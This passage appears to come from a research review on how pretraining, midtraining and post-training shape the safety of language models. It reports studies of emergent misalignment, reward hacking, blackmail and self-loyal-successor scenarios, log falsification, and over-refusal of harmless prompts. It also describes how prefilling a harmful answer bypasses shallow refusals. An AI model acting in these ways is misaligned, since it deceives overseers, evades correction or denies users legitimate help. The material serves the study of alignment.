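| Gemma-2-9B, harmless prompts refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful prompts answered | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
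| Qwen3-8B, harmless prompts refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Qwen's base model answered harmful prompts about half as often as the other two base models, which fits the earlier finding that Qwen's models already refuse before instruction tuning. ORPO lowered the rate by 72 points on Gemma and by only 30 on Qwen because Qwen had fewer harmful answers to remove, so the smaller drop doesn't mean ORPO works worse on Qwen.

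Refusals of harmless prompts matter just as much. After ordinary SFT, Llama refused 60 percent of the harmless prompts and still answered a third of the harmful ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown a large safety gain, but not that the model was refusing almost indiscriminately. The base models' figures for harmless prompts are less certain, because Nguyen and colleagues detected these refusals by matching phrases. Burnat and Davidson found a similar rule useless on a base model's long, wandering output.

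This experiment comes closer to separating the effects of different parts of post-training, since each base model went through a single, known kind of tuning. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of ORPO, though. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed pairs of responses and so used a different set of 11,179. ORPO's low rates could come from the method, the data or both.

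All four studies count answers to harmful requests, but none measures how often a base model would deceive its user or sabotage a task when working as an agent. They therefore test only part of what people mean by safe behavior in assistants.

### Selecting a character from pretraining

The nearly equal MMLU scores fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style of response to use with people. Li and Kim (2024) point out in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that the hypothesis is hard to test. When a tuned model fails at a mathematics problem, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but present its reasoning badly.

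Li and Kim proposed a narrower version of this hypothesis for safety. They argue that a model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and give it a few standard ways to refuse. They found that the internal states of aligned models lean toward refusal as their hypothesis predicts, but they acknowledge that safety training may also make subtler changes that the hypothesis misses.

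Qi and colleagues made the related claim that safety training in the models of the time was shallow. The chat models differed from their base models mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. In response to harmful requests, they nearly always opened with a stock refusal, which shaped the rest of the answer. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer instead, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half. Post-training could reduce this weakness. When the researchers added training examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn back to a refusal, the effect of safety training extended further into the answer.

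The persona selection model is a broader theory in the same tradition. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named it and stated it clearly, though they don't claim to have invented it. According to the model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. The theory resembles Harry Law's view that post-training selects among kinds of conduct already learned, but it is more specific about how the selection works.

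According to the theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and the models began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a program unasked is probably careless or malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like that kind of person. The theory also predicts that the effect will disappear if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because the same code is then only evidence of obedience, and experiments have found this.

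Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in tuned models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

The characters available from pretraining include villains, so the theory doesn't imply that pretraining makes assistants safe. In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips," the stock goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. If the theory is right, an assistant's safety depends on both stages of training, because pretraining supplies the safe and dangerous characters and post-training largely determines which one responds to the user.

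It is less clear what would refute the theory. Marks and colleagues say that conduct very unlike any human or fictional character would count against it. They also discuss a case in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologized and said that it does. Their best guess is that the underlying model was trying to portray a coherent character and failed. That may be correct, but if humanlike conduct supports the theory and strange conduct is explained as a failed portrayal, conduct alone can hardly refute it.

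Comparing base and tuned models is a sharper test of whether post-training only selects a character. If so, post-training shouldn't change text that the character isn't writing, and everything inside the tuned model should have a counterpart in the base model. Neither prediction holds completely.

A coin-flip experiment tests the first prediction. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to assign one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and ended the text just before the result. In one version, heads led to a probability puzzle and tails to a request for help with mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it favored whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about even odds. This comparison mostly avoids the prompt confound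 because both models read the same text and neither had to play the assistant.

The user was supposed to be writing that line, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own part. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the model may have acquired preferences of its own. They think the result is evidence against the view that a tuned model only predicts text, but they don't think it shows which explanation is right.

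As for the second prediction, some internal features appear only after post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1 percent of the total, but they often relate to conduct specific to assistants, such as refusal. The exception is minor for a theory of how assistants behave in general, but serious for anyone using that theory to explain why they refuse.

The strongest evidence against the theory would be a tuned model that pursued a goal that none of its characters had. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior without any characters to draw on, since networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human examples. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier post-training could make the theory less accurate. Their intuition, which they don't back with measurements, is that this didn't happen during 2025, even though post-training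 grew substantially.

### Where refusal sits inside a model

Arora and colleagues compared the weights of base and tuned models as well as their answers. Their method ranks post-training's changes to the weights by how much each matters to refusal. They tied refusal to 1 percent of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2 percent in a 1-billion-parameter version. Removing post-training's changes to that 1 percent raised the larger model's StrongREJECT score from 2.6 to 84.0 but lowered its mathematics score only from 81.0 to 79.5. Removing the changes to an equal share of weights chosen by a rival method also eliminated most refusals, but it made the model much worse at following instructions. So the 1 percent seems fairly specific to refusal.

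The score of 84.0 is also far above the base model's 52.7. The altered model still had the other 99 percent of its post-training, including the ability to follow instructions, so it could give better answers to harmful requests than the base model could. Post-training had made the model more capable of helping with harm and had also taught it to refuse, and comparing the base and tuned models' scores shows only the net effect. The 31-point gap suggests that this comparison understates how much the refusals reduce harmful answers. It isn't a clean measure of the added capability, though, because the researchers searched for the weights that mattered most on this kind of request and gave the base model a different prompt.

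Refusal works differently inside different models. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and then for the parts of the network that turn this pattern into a refusal. In all three of their models, ordinary SFT and ORPO produced patterns more similar to each other than to the pattern from SFT with reasoning. In Llama, the most influential part after ordinary SFT was an attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, and its effect was to reduce refusal. After SFT with reasoning, the most influential part was an MLP block, a component that processes each token separately, and it strongly promoted refusal. After ORPO, the influence was spread over several MLP blocks.

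Qwen is the most instructive case because two of the methods gave nearly the same result. Its rate of harmful answers was 4.3 percent after SFT with reasoning and 3.8 percent after ORPO. Yet one late MLP block worked strongly against refusal in the SFT version, while the late blocks promoted refusal in the ORPO version. Two models can therefore be almost equally safe on a test but rely on different internal mechanisms. The finer details deserve some caution, because when the researchers ran one Gemma model twice under the same conditions, it switched between refusing and complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

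OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines good conduct in general, not just refusal. In earlier work, the company had fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and found that internal features of misaligned characters became more active. This time the researchers looked for features that became less active, using a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features) that they had trained on the GPT-4o base model.

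The feature that weakened most is normally very active where the assistant's answer begins. On web pages, it responds to clear, practical explanations that reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's tone, so they named it the "assistant persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the misaligned models, the share of misaligned answers fell below 1 percent and the text stayed coherent. Strengthening many of the other helpful features could also restore good conduct to some degree.

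Strengthening these features was enough to realign a misaligned model, but weakening many of them in the original, well-behaved model did little to make it misaligned. The original model mostly didn't depend on any one of them, perhaps because they back each other up. OpenAI interprets these features as protecting against misalignment, whereas the misaligned-character features actively drive it.

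### Why the mechanism doesn't reveal the training

Finding the switch that controls a light doesn't tell anyone who wired the house, and the same problem arises with the weights of a language model. If a model goes through SFT, DPO and RL, the total change in its weights is the sum of the changes from each stage:

W(tuned) − W(base) = Δ(SFT) + Δ(DPO) + Δ(RL)

Arora and colleagues started from the total change, which many different combinations of SFT and RL changes could produce. SFT might have made nearly all of the changes that matter for refusal, RL might have made them, or SFT might have made them too strong and RL might have reduced them. Knowing that these changes are in 1 percent of the parameters doesn't help determine which of these happened. It also doesn't mean that 1 percent of the training was responsible, since the effect of a very large amount of data can be concentrated in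 a small set of weights.

The same difficulty arises with features. Because OpenAI trained its tool on the base model, the assistant persona feature probably has roots in pretraining. But it could have come from how-to articles written by people or from chatbot answers that ended up on the web, and which cause deserves the credit depends on which origin is right. The feature's strong link to the start of an assistant's turn needs a separate explanation. Post-training is the obvious candidate, though a base model trained on enough transcripts might already have part of that link.

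Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models learn the concept of harmfulness in pretraining, because even the first layers of most of their tuned models affect refusal. This inference has a similar problem. They had fine-tuned every layer, including the first, so fine-tuning could partly explain the effect.

They could link each mechanism to a training method only because they had trained the models themselves, one method at a time. A commercial assistant goes through many methods in sequence, so finding a late MLP block that favors refusal doesn't show which method produced it. With the intermediate copies available for Olmo 3, a researcher could check for the refusal weights after SFT, DPO and RL, and see when they changed. That would identify the stage, but to identify the examples responsible, someone would still have to retrain the model without them.

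## Changing what a model reads in pretraining

The surest way to learn how a set of training documents affected a model is to train another model without them. A few research groups have done this with pretraining text, mostly to test a concern about writing on AI. The web contains many stories about machines that deceive their makers, and many technical articles explaining why a real system might do the same. A model that has learned from this material and is then told it is an AI might behave like those machines. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

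Some readers made this complaint to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and asked it to stop publishing such stories. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It thinks post-training affects a model's alignment much more than pretraining, which it calls a "minority influence" (as quoted by a reader in the comments).

### Four models that read different things about AI

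Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the question. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text, and another from text with nearly everything about AI removed. The remaining two learned from the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AIs behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

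To test the models, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can either make the successor share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values while fooling the evaluators. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

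The researchers then had several other models write documents about AIs in the situations from the article questions. For each question, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI makes the bad choice and about 2,800 in which it makes the good one, including news stories, research papers and film plots. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so the researchers could test whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the documents.

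The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after post-training. The "after" figures come from tests with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
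|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| With misaligned-AI documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| With aligned-AI documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Among the base models, adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and the effect was almost as large on the textbook questions as on the article questions. Documents about misbehaving AIs added only six points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook questions. Filtering helped on both sets, but much less than adding documents about well-behaved AIs did.

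### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of responses. They still behaved differently afterward, so post-training alone did not determine their behavior. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time and the model with aligned-AI documents 9 percent. Without the prompt, the figures were 35 and 13 percent.

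Post-training did not improve the best model, though. With a prompt that called it only an AI assistant, its rate was 12 percent, slightly higher than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data: the safety examples they borrowed from Olmo 3 teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while their test questions are about deception and seeking power. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the experiment is a poor comparison of pretraining and post-training, because only the pretraining documents covered the subject of the test.

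The oddest result is the model with misaligned-AI documents. It was the worst of the four base models, but after post-training its rate was 21 percent, well below the unfiltered model's 34. The self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts the reverse. This also changes what we should conclude from the success of the aligned-AI documents:

gain from aligned-AI documents = 33.5 − 9.3 = 24.2 points
gain from misaligned-AI documents = 33.5 − 20.9 = 12.6 points

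The bad examples produced about half the benefit of the good ones, and more than two thirds on the textbook questions (16.8 points out of 24.2). Both sets of documents describe an AI weighing a serious choice and explain why it rejected the alternative. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading about such choices at all, and only the rest from reading about AIs that chose well.

Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that learns early to represent bad conduct may be easier to train out of it later. But their other runs complicate this. When they added the misaligned-AI documents only during midtraining, the base model's rate on the article questions rose to 67 percent. When they instead added them in a final billion tokens after midtraining, it rose to 74 percent. After post-training, these two models were at 42 and 43 percent, clearly worse than the unfiltered model. The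 same kind of document lowered the final rate when the model read it throughout training but raised it when the model read it near the end. The late versions also used about a tenth as many added tokens, so either the timing or the amount could be responsible.

The aligned-AI documents worked whenever they were added. The final rate was 14 percent when they were added in midtraining and 9 percent when they were added at the very end. Developers could therefore use them without repeating pretraining.

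Because of the cost, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Their error bars cover changes in the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, but not variation between training runs. A gap of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. The reversal with misaligned-AI documents is less certain, especially since that model became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned-AI documents stayed the same. The researchers looked for a mistake in their set-up and found no obvious one.

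### What the questions can show

A model that guesses between two options would score 50 percent. The unfiltered base model's 45 percent is close to that, and this model also had the strongest tendency of the group to favor an option because of its position. Some of the drop from 45 to 9 percent could therefore come from the model learning to tell the options apart. That would still be a real change, but saying the documents taught the model which answer an AI should give is a weaker claim than saying they removed a tendency to misbehave. Guessing can't fully explain the results, because the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI and still did better than chance.

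Another worry is that the training documents were too similar to the test questions. The results on the textbook questions partly address this, because the models improved even though no document described those situations. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping topics, so the textbook set is still fairly close to the training documents. Tice and colleagues also tried less similar material. They added a steadfast AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and they tried stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. Both worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers accept that similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the difference, though another possible reason is that much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery.

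The filter also removed text that wasn't mainly about AI, because the researchers used a broad list of keywords to avoid missing anything. They removed every document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000," and every document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills." This took out 9 percent of the pretraining text, including many articles on science, software and military affairs, and the researchers repeated other documents to fill the gap. The fall from 45 to 31 percent is the combined effect of these changes, so it is only suggestive evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. Tice and colleagues didn't train another model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed to check.

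The test does respond to known misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, also raised the scores of all four models. The model with aligned-AI documents started out better but became broadly misaligned about as easily as the others. More ordinary training, on Python code and multiple-choice questions, left all the models' final rates roughly unchanged.

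A model can also score well without training on such documents. OLMo 2, an earlier open model of about the same size from the Allen Institute, never trained on Tice and colleagues' documents and scored 8 percent with the same prompt. It differs from the four models in many other ways, so we can't tell from this result why its rate was low.

### The same documents in a larger model

A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly might still cheat on a programming task. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment that used some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models.

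The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 aligned-AI documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on 230,000 misaligned-AI documents. They did not train the third on either set. Each version then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effects. All three versions ended up about equally capable.

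On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the aligned-AI version did best and the misaligned-AI version did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three versions were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three also gave far more aligned answers than the original models had.

On seven chat tests, the order mostly disappeared. The tests included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who plans to replace it. The aligned-AI and misaligned-AI versions scored similarly on five tests. The aligned-AI version did better on the blackmail test, but the misaligned-AI version did better on a benchmark about sustained concern for human well-being. Both equaled or beat the version that had read neither set on every chat test.

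This resembles the puzzle in the original data, where bad examples also helped. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in the story behaved. It also raises the less welcome possibility that models that have read thousands of stories about AI dilemmas get better at recognizing a test. The experiment did not control for this.

The agentic tests gave the model opportunities to break rules secretly and programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly. The aligned-AI version was the best at avoiding colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but the worst on a test that involved checking long documents. Outside the two-option questions, additional RL changed the scores more than either set of documents did, which fits the AI Futures Project's view that post-training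 matters more.

It would be easy to call this a failed replication. But on the one kind of test that both groups ran, they agree about the direction of the effect, and almost everything else differed:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, well behind the frontier | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens, after pretraining only |
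| Other text in that stage | Mixed with ordinary training text | None |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO with safety examples, no RL | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, no safety examples |
| Tests of conduct | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat tests and agentic tests |

The closest match to OpenAI's experiment is the model that got its aligned-AI documents in the last billion tokens of base training, but its post-training was different in kind from OpenAI's, and that difference may matter most. Tice and colleagues suspect that the documents give safety training something to build on. If so, OpenAI's experiment, which had no safety training, left out the step in which the documents would help. As in the earlier two-safeguard example, OpenAI measured the effect of A with B missing, and the two might work only together. It is also possible that the documents never influence what an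 agent does, whatever the post-training. Giving a model of this size the documents and then ordinary safety training would help to decide between these explanations, but neither group did this.

### When the examples disagree with the documents

Developers can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation a model will encounter, and they hope that this kind of midtraining, on documents about principles, will fill the gaps. In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed model spec midtraining, which uses the model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) credits them with first showing that midtraining can improve a model's behavior in situations its fine-tuning never covered. Baines and colleagues found the same kind of effect, then looked for conditions under which it fails.

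The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter with seven rules or by picking the cheapest ship. Since the world is fictional, the model can't have learned about it from the web. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy read about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another read about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximizing profit always meant choosing the same ship.

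When the two motives later conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the profit copy chose profit 92 percent of the time. The copies differed only in their midtraining documents, so those documents determined which motive each copy learned from identical examples. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that midtraining text can cause a model to act on one motive instead of another.

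It was also fragile. The researchers replaced 2 percent of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter copy's rate fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the profit copy's fell from 92 to 46 percent. Yet in conversation, the altered charter copy recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so interviewing it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

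Two other tests showed limits on how well the documents fill gaps. In one, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The models learned those five with or without the charter documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, but from 26 to only 37 percent in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when the documents described these two rules in general terms, without showing models obeying them. In the other test, the researchers replaced SFT with RL on a different Gemma model. The documents had raised charter-following by 34 percent with SFT, but raised it by only 8 percent with RL and no written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest ship.

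These results seem to support the view that post-training determines behavior where its examples are clear, and that earlier text matters where they are ambiguous or don't cover the case. I would not extend this too far, because the charter came from an invented world and was described in only 190 million tokens. Norms that appear throughout trillions of tokens of human writing are much more deeply ingrained, and 164 examples might not override them so easily. Baines and colleagues also warn that leading companies may use a different training recipe. Anthropic, which trains on stories and on documents about its constitution, may well have better methods.

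The evidence on emergent misalignment is also mixed. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on tasks made a model misbehave more broadly. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which reviews their work, documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character eliminated the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a similar idea on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The documents didn't protect the model. It had already been through post-training when it read them, so the order of training is one possible reason for the different outcome.

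### Rewriting harmful text

Documents about AI are a small part of what a model reads, and developers can also change how the rest of the text treats harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on data they had changed in several ways. They built a classifier to score web pages for harmful content, then had another model rewrite many of the harmful pages to explain the harm, rather than deleting them. For example, a picture-gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

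They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely refuses, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict it. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam can drop any continuation likely to lead to the tag.

On standard safety benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, with no loss on general tests of ability, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The result shows that pretraining can make a small model considerably safer. It is much weaker evidence on whether ordinary human writing makes models safe, because much of the added material was machine-written and some of it consisted of refusals. Models usually learn refusals in post-training, so Maini and colleagues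 had in effect moved part of the safety training to an earlier stage.

The timing study by Sam and colleagues used the same data and the same size of model, with 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Introducing the safety material later worked better in ordinary use, while including it from the start worked better with SafeBeam. Both advantages remained after instruction tuning that included safety examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The models that had started the safety material after 20 percent of pretraining held up best in ordinary use.

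A later start was not always better. The researchers also attacked the models with strings of text optimized to make them comply. In ordinary use, the timing made no noticeable difference to how often these attacks succeeded, but with SafeBeam, the models with a delayed start resisted much better than the one that had the material from the beginning. Starting early also had benefits, including slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests.

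Sam and colleagues' model, which read only safe text, did poorly, while Tice and colleagues' filtered model improved. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues removed writing about AI and tested choices about AI, whereas Sam and colleagues removed all kinds of harmful content and tested whether the model would help with it. A model that has never read about a crime may have no basis for refusing to help with one. In both studies, adding text that explains bad conduct worked better than removing bad text.

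Timing and the amount of safety material varied together in this study. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount can't explain everything. However, there could still be an ideal amount, with safety falling off on either side of it, which would produce the same pattern even if timing made no difference. Separating the two effects requires giving each model the same amount of added text at a different point. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this kind of design. It attaches first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents and compares different starting stages with matched data and identical post-training.

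## Removing or replacing stages of post-training

Developers can also keep pretraining the same and skip or change a stage of post-training. Outsiders can rarely do this with a leading commercial model, because they have neither its base model nor its post-training data. A few of the companies that make these models have published results from such experiments.

### Gemini without the later stages

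Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes a 2026 test in which the company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash SFT on Gemini's own mixture of examples and no further training. The team compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through RL and the rest of Google's post-training.

Some of the tests put the model in an alignment dilemma, and an AI grader recorded how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware of being tested. Other tests counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. In a reward hacking test, the model worked on an algorithmic problem with a timing script that it couldn't edit, and the grader counted the runs in which the model cheated in any way. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users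 of Google's AI Studio and had graders look for bad behavior in the reasoning and the answers.

The SFT-only models and the production models scored remarkably similarly across the tests, which the team hadn't expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, and not from later stages such as RL. It limits this claim to Gemini and says future versions may differ. It also plans to focus on SFT to make Gemini safer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the experiment among projects meant to influence Gemini's production training, so a wrong conclusion could do practical harm.

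The title credits SFT alone, which is more than the experiment can support:

what the team measured = rate(pretraining + SFT + later stages) − rate(pretraining + SFT)

effect of SFT = rate(pretraining + SFT) − rate(pretraining)

The post has no results for the pretrained models without SFT, as a reader pointed out in the comments, so its results could be due mostly to pretraining or mostly to SFT. Testing those models would help distinguish the two, though their scores would depend on the prompt, as with any base model.

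A difference near zero doesn't mean that the later stages had no influence on safety either. RL might make a model more careful with harmful requests in one part of training and more inclined to cheat in another, so that the two effects cancel out. Or RL might teach the same lessons as SFT. It would then look useless in this test for the same reason that safeguard A did when B was already present, but it could still work on a model that had learned nothing about safety from SFT. Another reader asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as in production. If it hadn't, the comparison changed SFT as well as removing the later stages.

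The results from user prompts have a further problem: the team says that many of the graders' positive findings are probably false positives. Suppose graders wrongly flag 2 percent of answers, and one model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of answers and another in 0.3 percent. The measured rates would be about 2.1 and 2.3 percent, so the models would look almost the same even though one misbehaved three times as often.

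One commenter's explanation is that Google's post-training team may just be bad at safety RL. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured only the RL that Google used, and better RL might have changed the scores.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during post-training and found that SFT largely set them. Preference optimization on widely used datasets hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values. When the researchers made synthetic comparisons with a wider gap in values, preference optimization could override what SFT had taught. Someone who had tested only the usual datasets might have concluded that preference optimization can't change a model's values.

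### Replacing refusals with safe completions

In a cleaner experiment, OpenAI replaced one kind of safety training with another. Its earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. The o3 model refused a malicious-sounding question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but answered in full a more technical version that asked for the same information.

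Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's intent. In the SFT stage, a reasoning model sees the safety policy and writes an example response, which can be a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. The model in training then learns to produce that response without seeing the policy. In the RL stage, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

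r = h × s

A dangerous answer receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal receives little because it doesn't help the user, but a refusal that points the user to something useful can still receive a good reward.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models using a setup like o4-mini's, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The two models had the same design, pretraining text and amount of safety training. The researchers also compared two released models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, but these also differed in design, training data and general ability. Human reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

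| Reviewers' judgment | Controlled pair: refusals | Controlled pair: safe completions | o3 (refusals) | GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety score, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| More helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness rose by nearly the same amount in both pairs, at 23 and 24 points. The average safety score rose by 0.06 in the controlled pair and 0.13 in the released pair. Someone who had seen only the released models might therefore have credited safe completions with about twice the safety improvement that the controlled experiment found.

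Automated grading on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts also showed a weaker result for the controlled pair than for GPT-5 Thinking and o3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety when the intent was unclear but left it about the same for malicious prompts, with a slight decline on those about illicit behavior. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was more helpful.

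GPT-5's other improvements could explain the extra gain in the released pair. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models are better at learning safe completions. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to use the old refusal training on a model as capable as GPT-5. In the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues changed the SFT examples and the RL reward together, so they can't say which change made the difference. Training two more models, each with only one of the changes, would separate their effects.

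### RL with better and worse rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues changed only part of the RL stage. They wrote synthetic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in health, law, engineering and other fields. They trained two OpenAI models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One model received only standard RL data. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that data with the synthetic conversations and rewarded good behavior in them.

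The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and good conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline. In another run, the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations, and that model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

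The gains depended on which answers Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded, not just on training with difficult conversations. They trained another model on the same prompts but rewarded it for ordinary helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the original rewards improved on seven.

The new model also refused more often, which might explain its higher scores. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out prompts that only one model refused, and those may be unusual. The average gain was also smaller,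 at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests based on real user traffic.

Another experiment in the same paper has a weaker control. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to test how well their good behavior would last. The model trained with the new RL then scored 0.07 lower on a set of alignment questions, while a comparison model scored 0.46 lower. But the comparison model had no RL at all, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, any long run of RL might have given the same protection.

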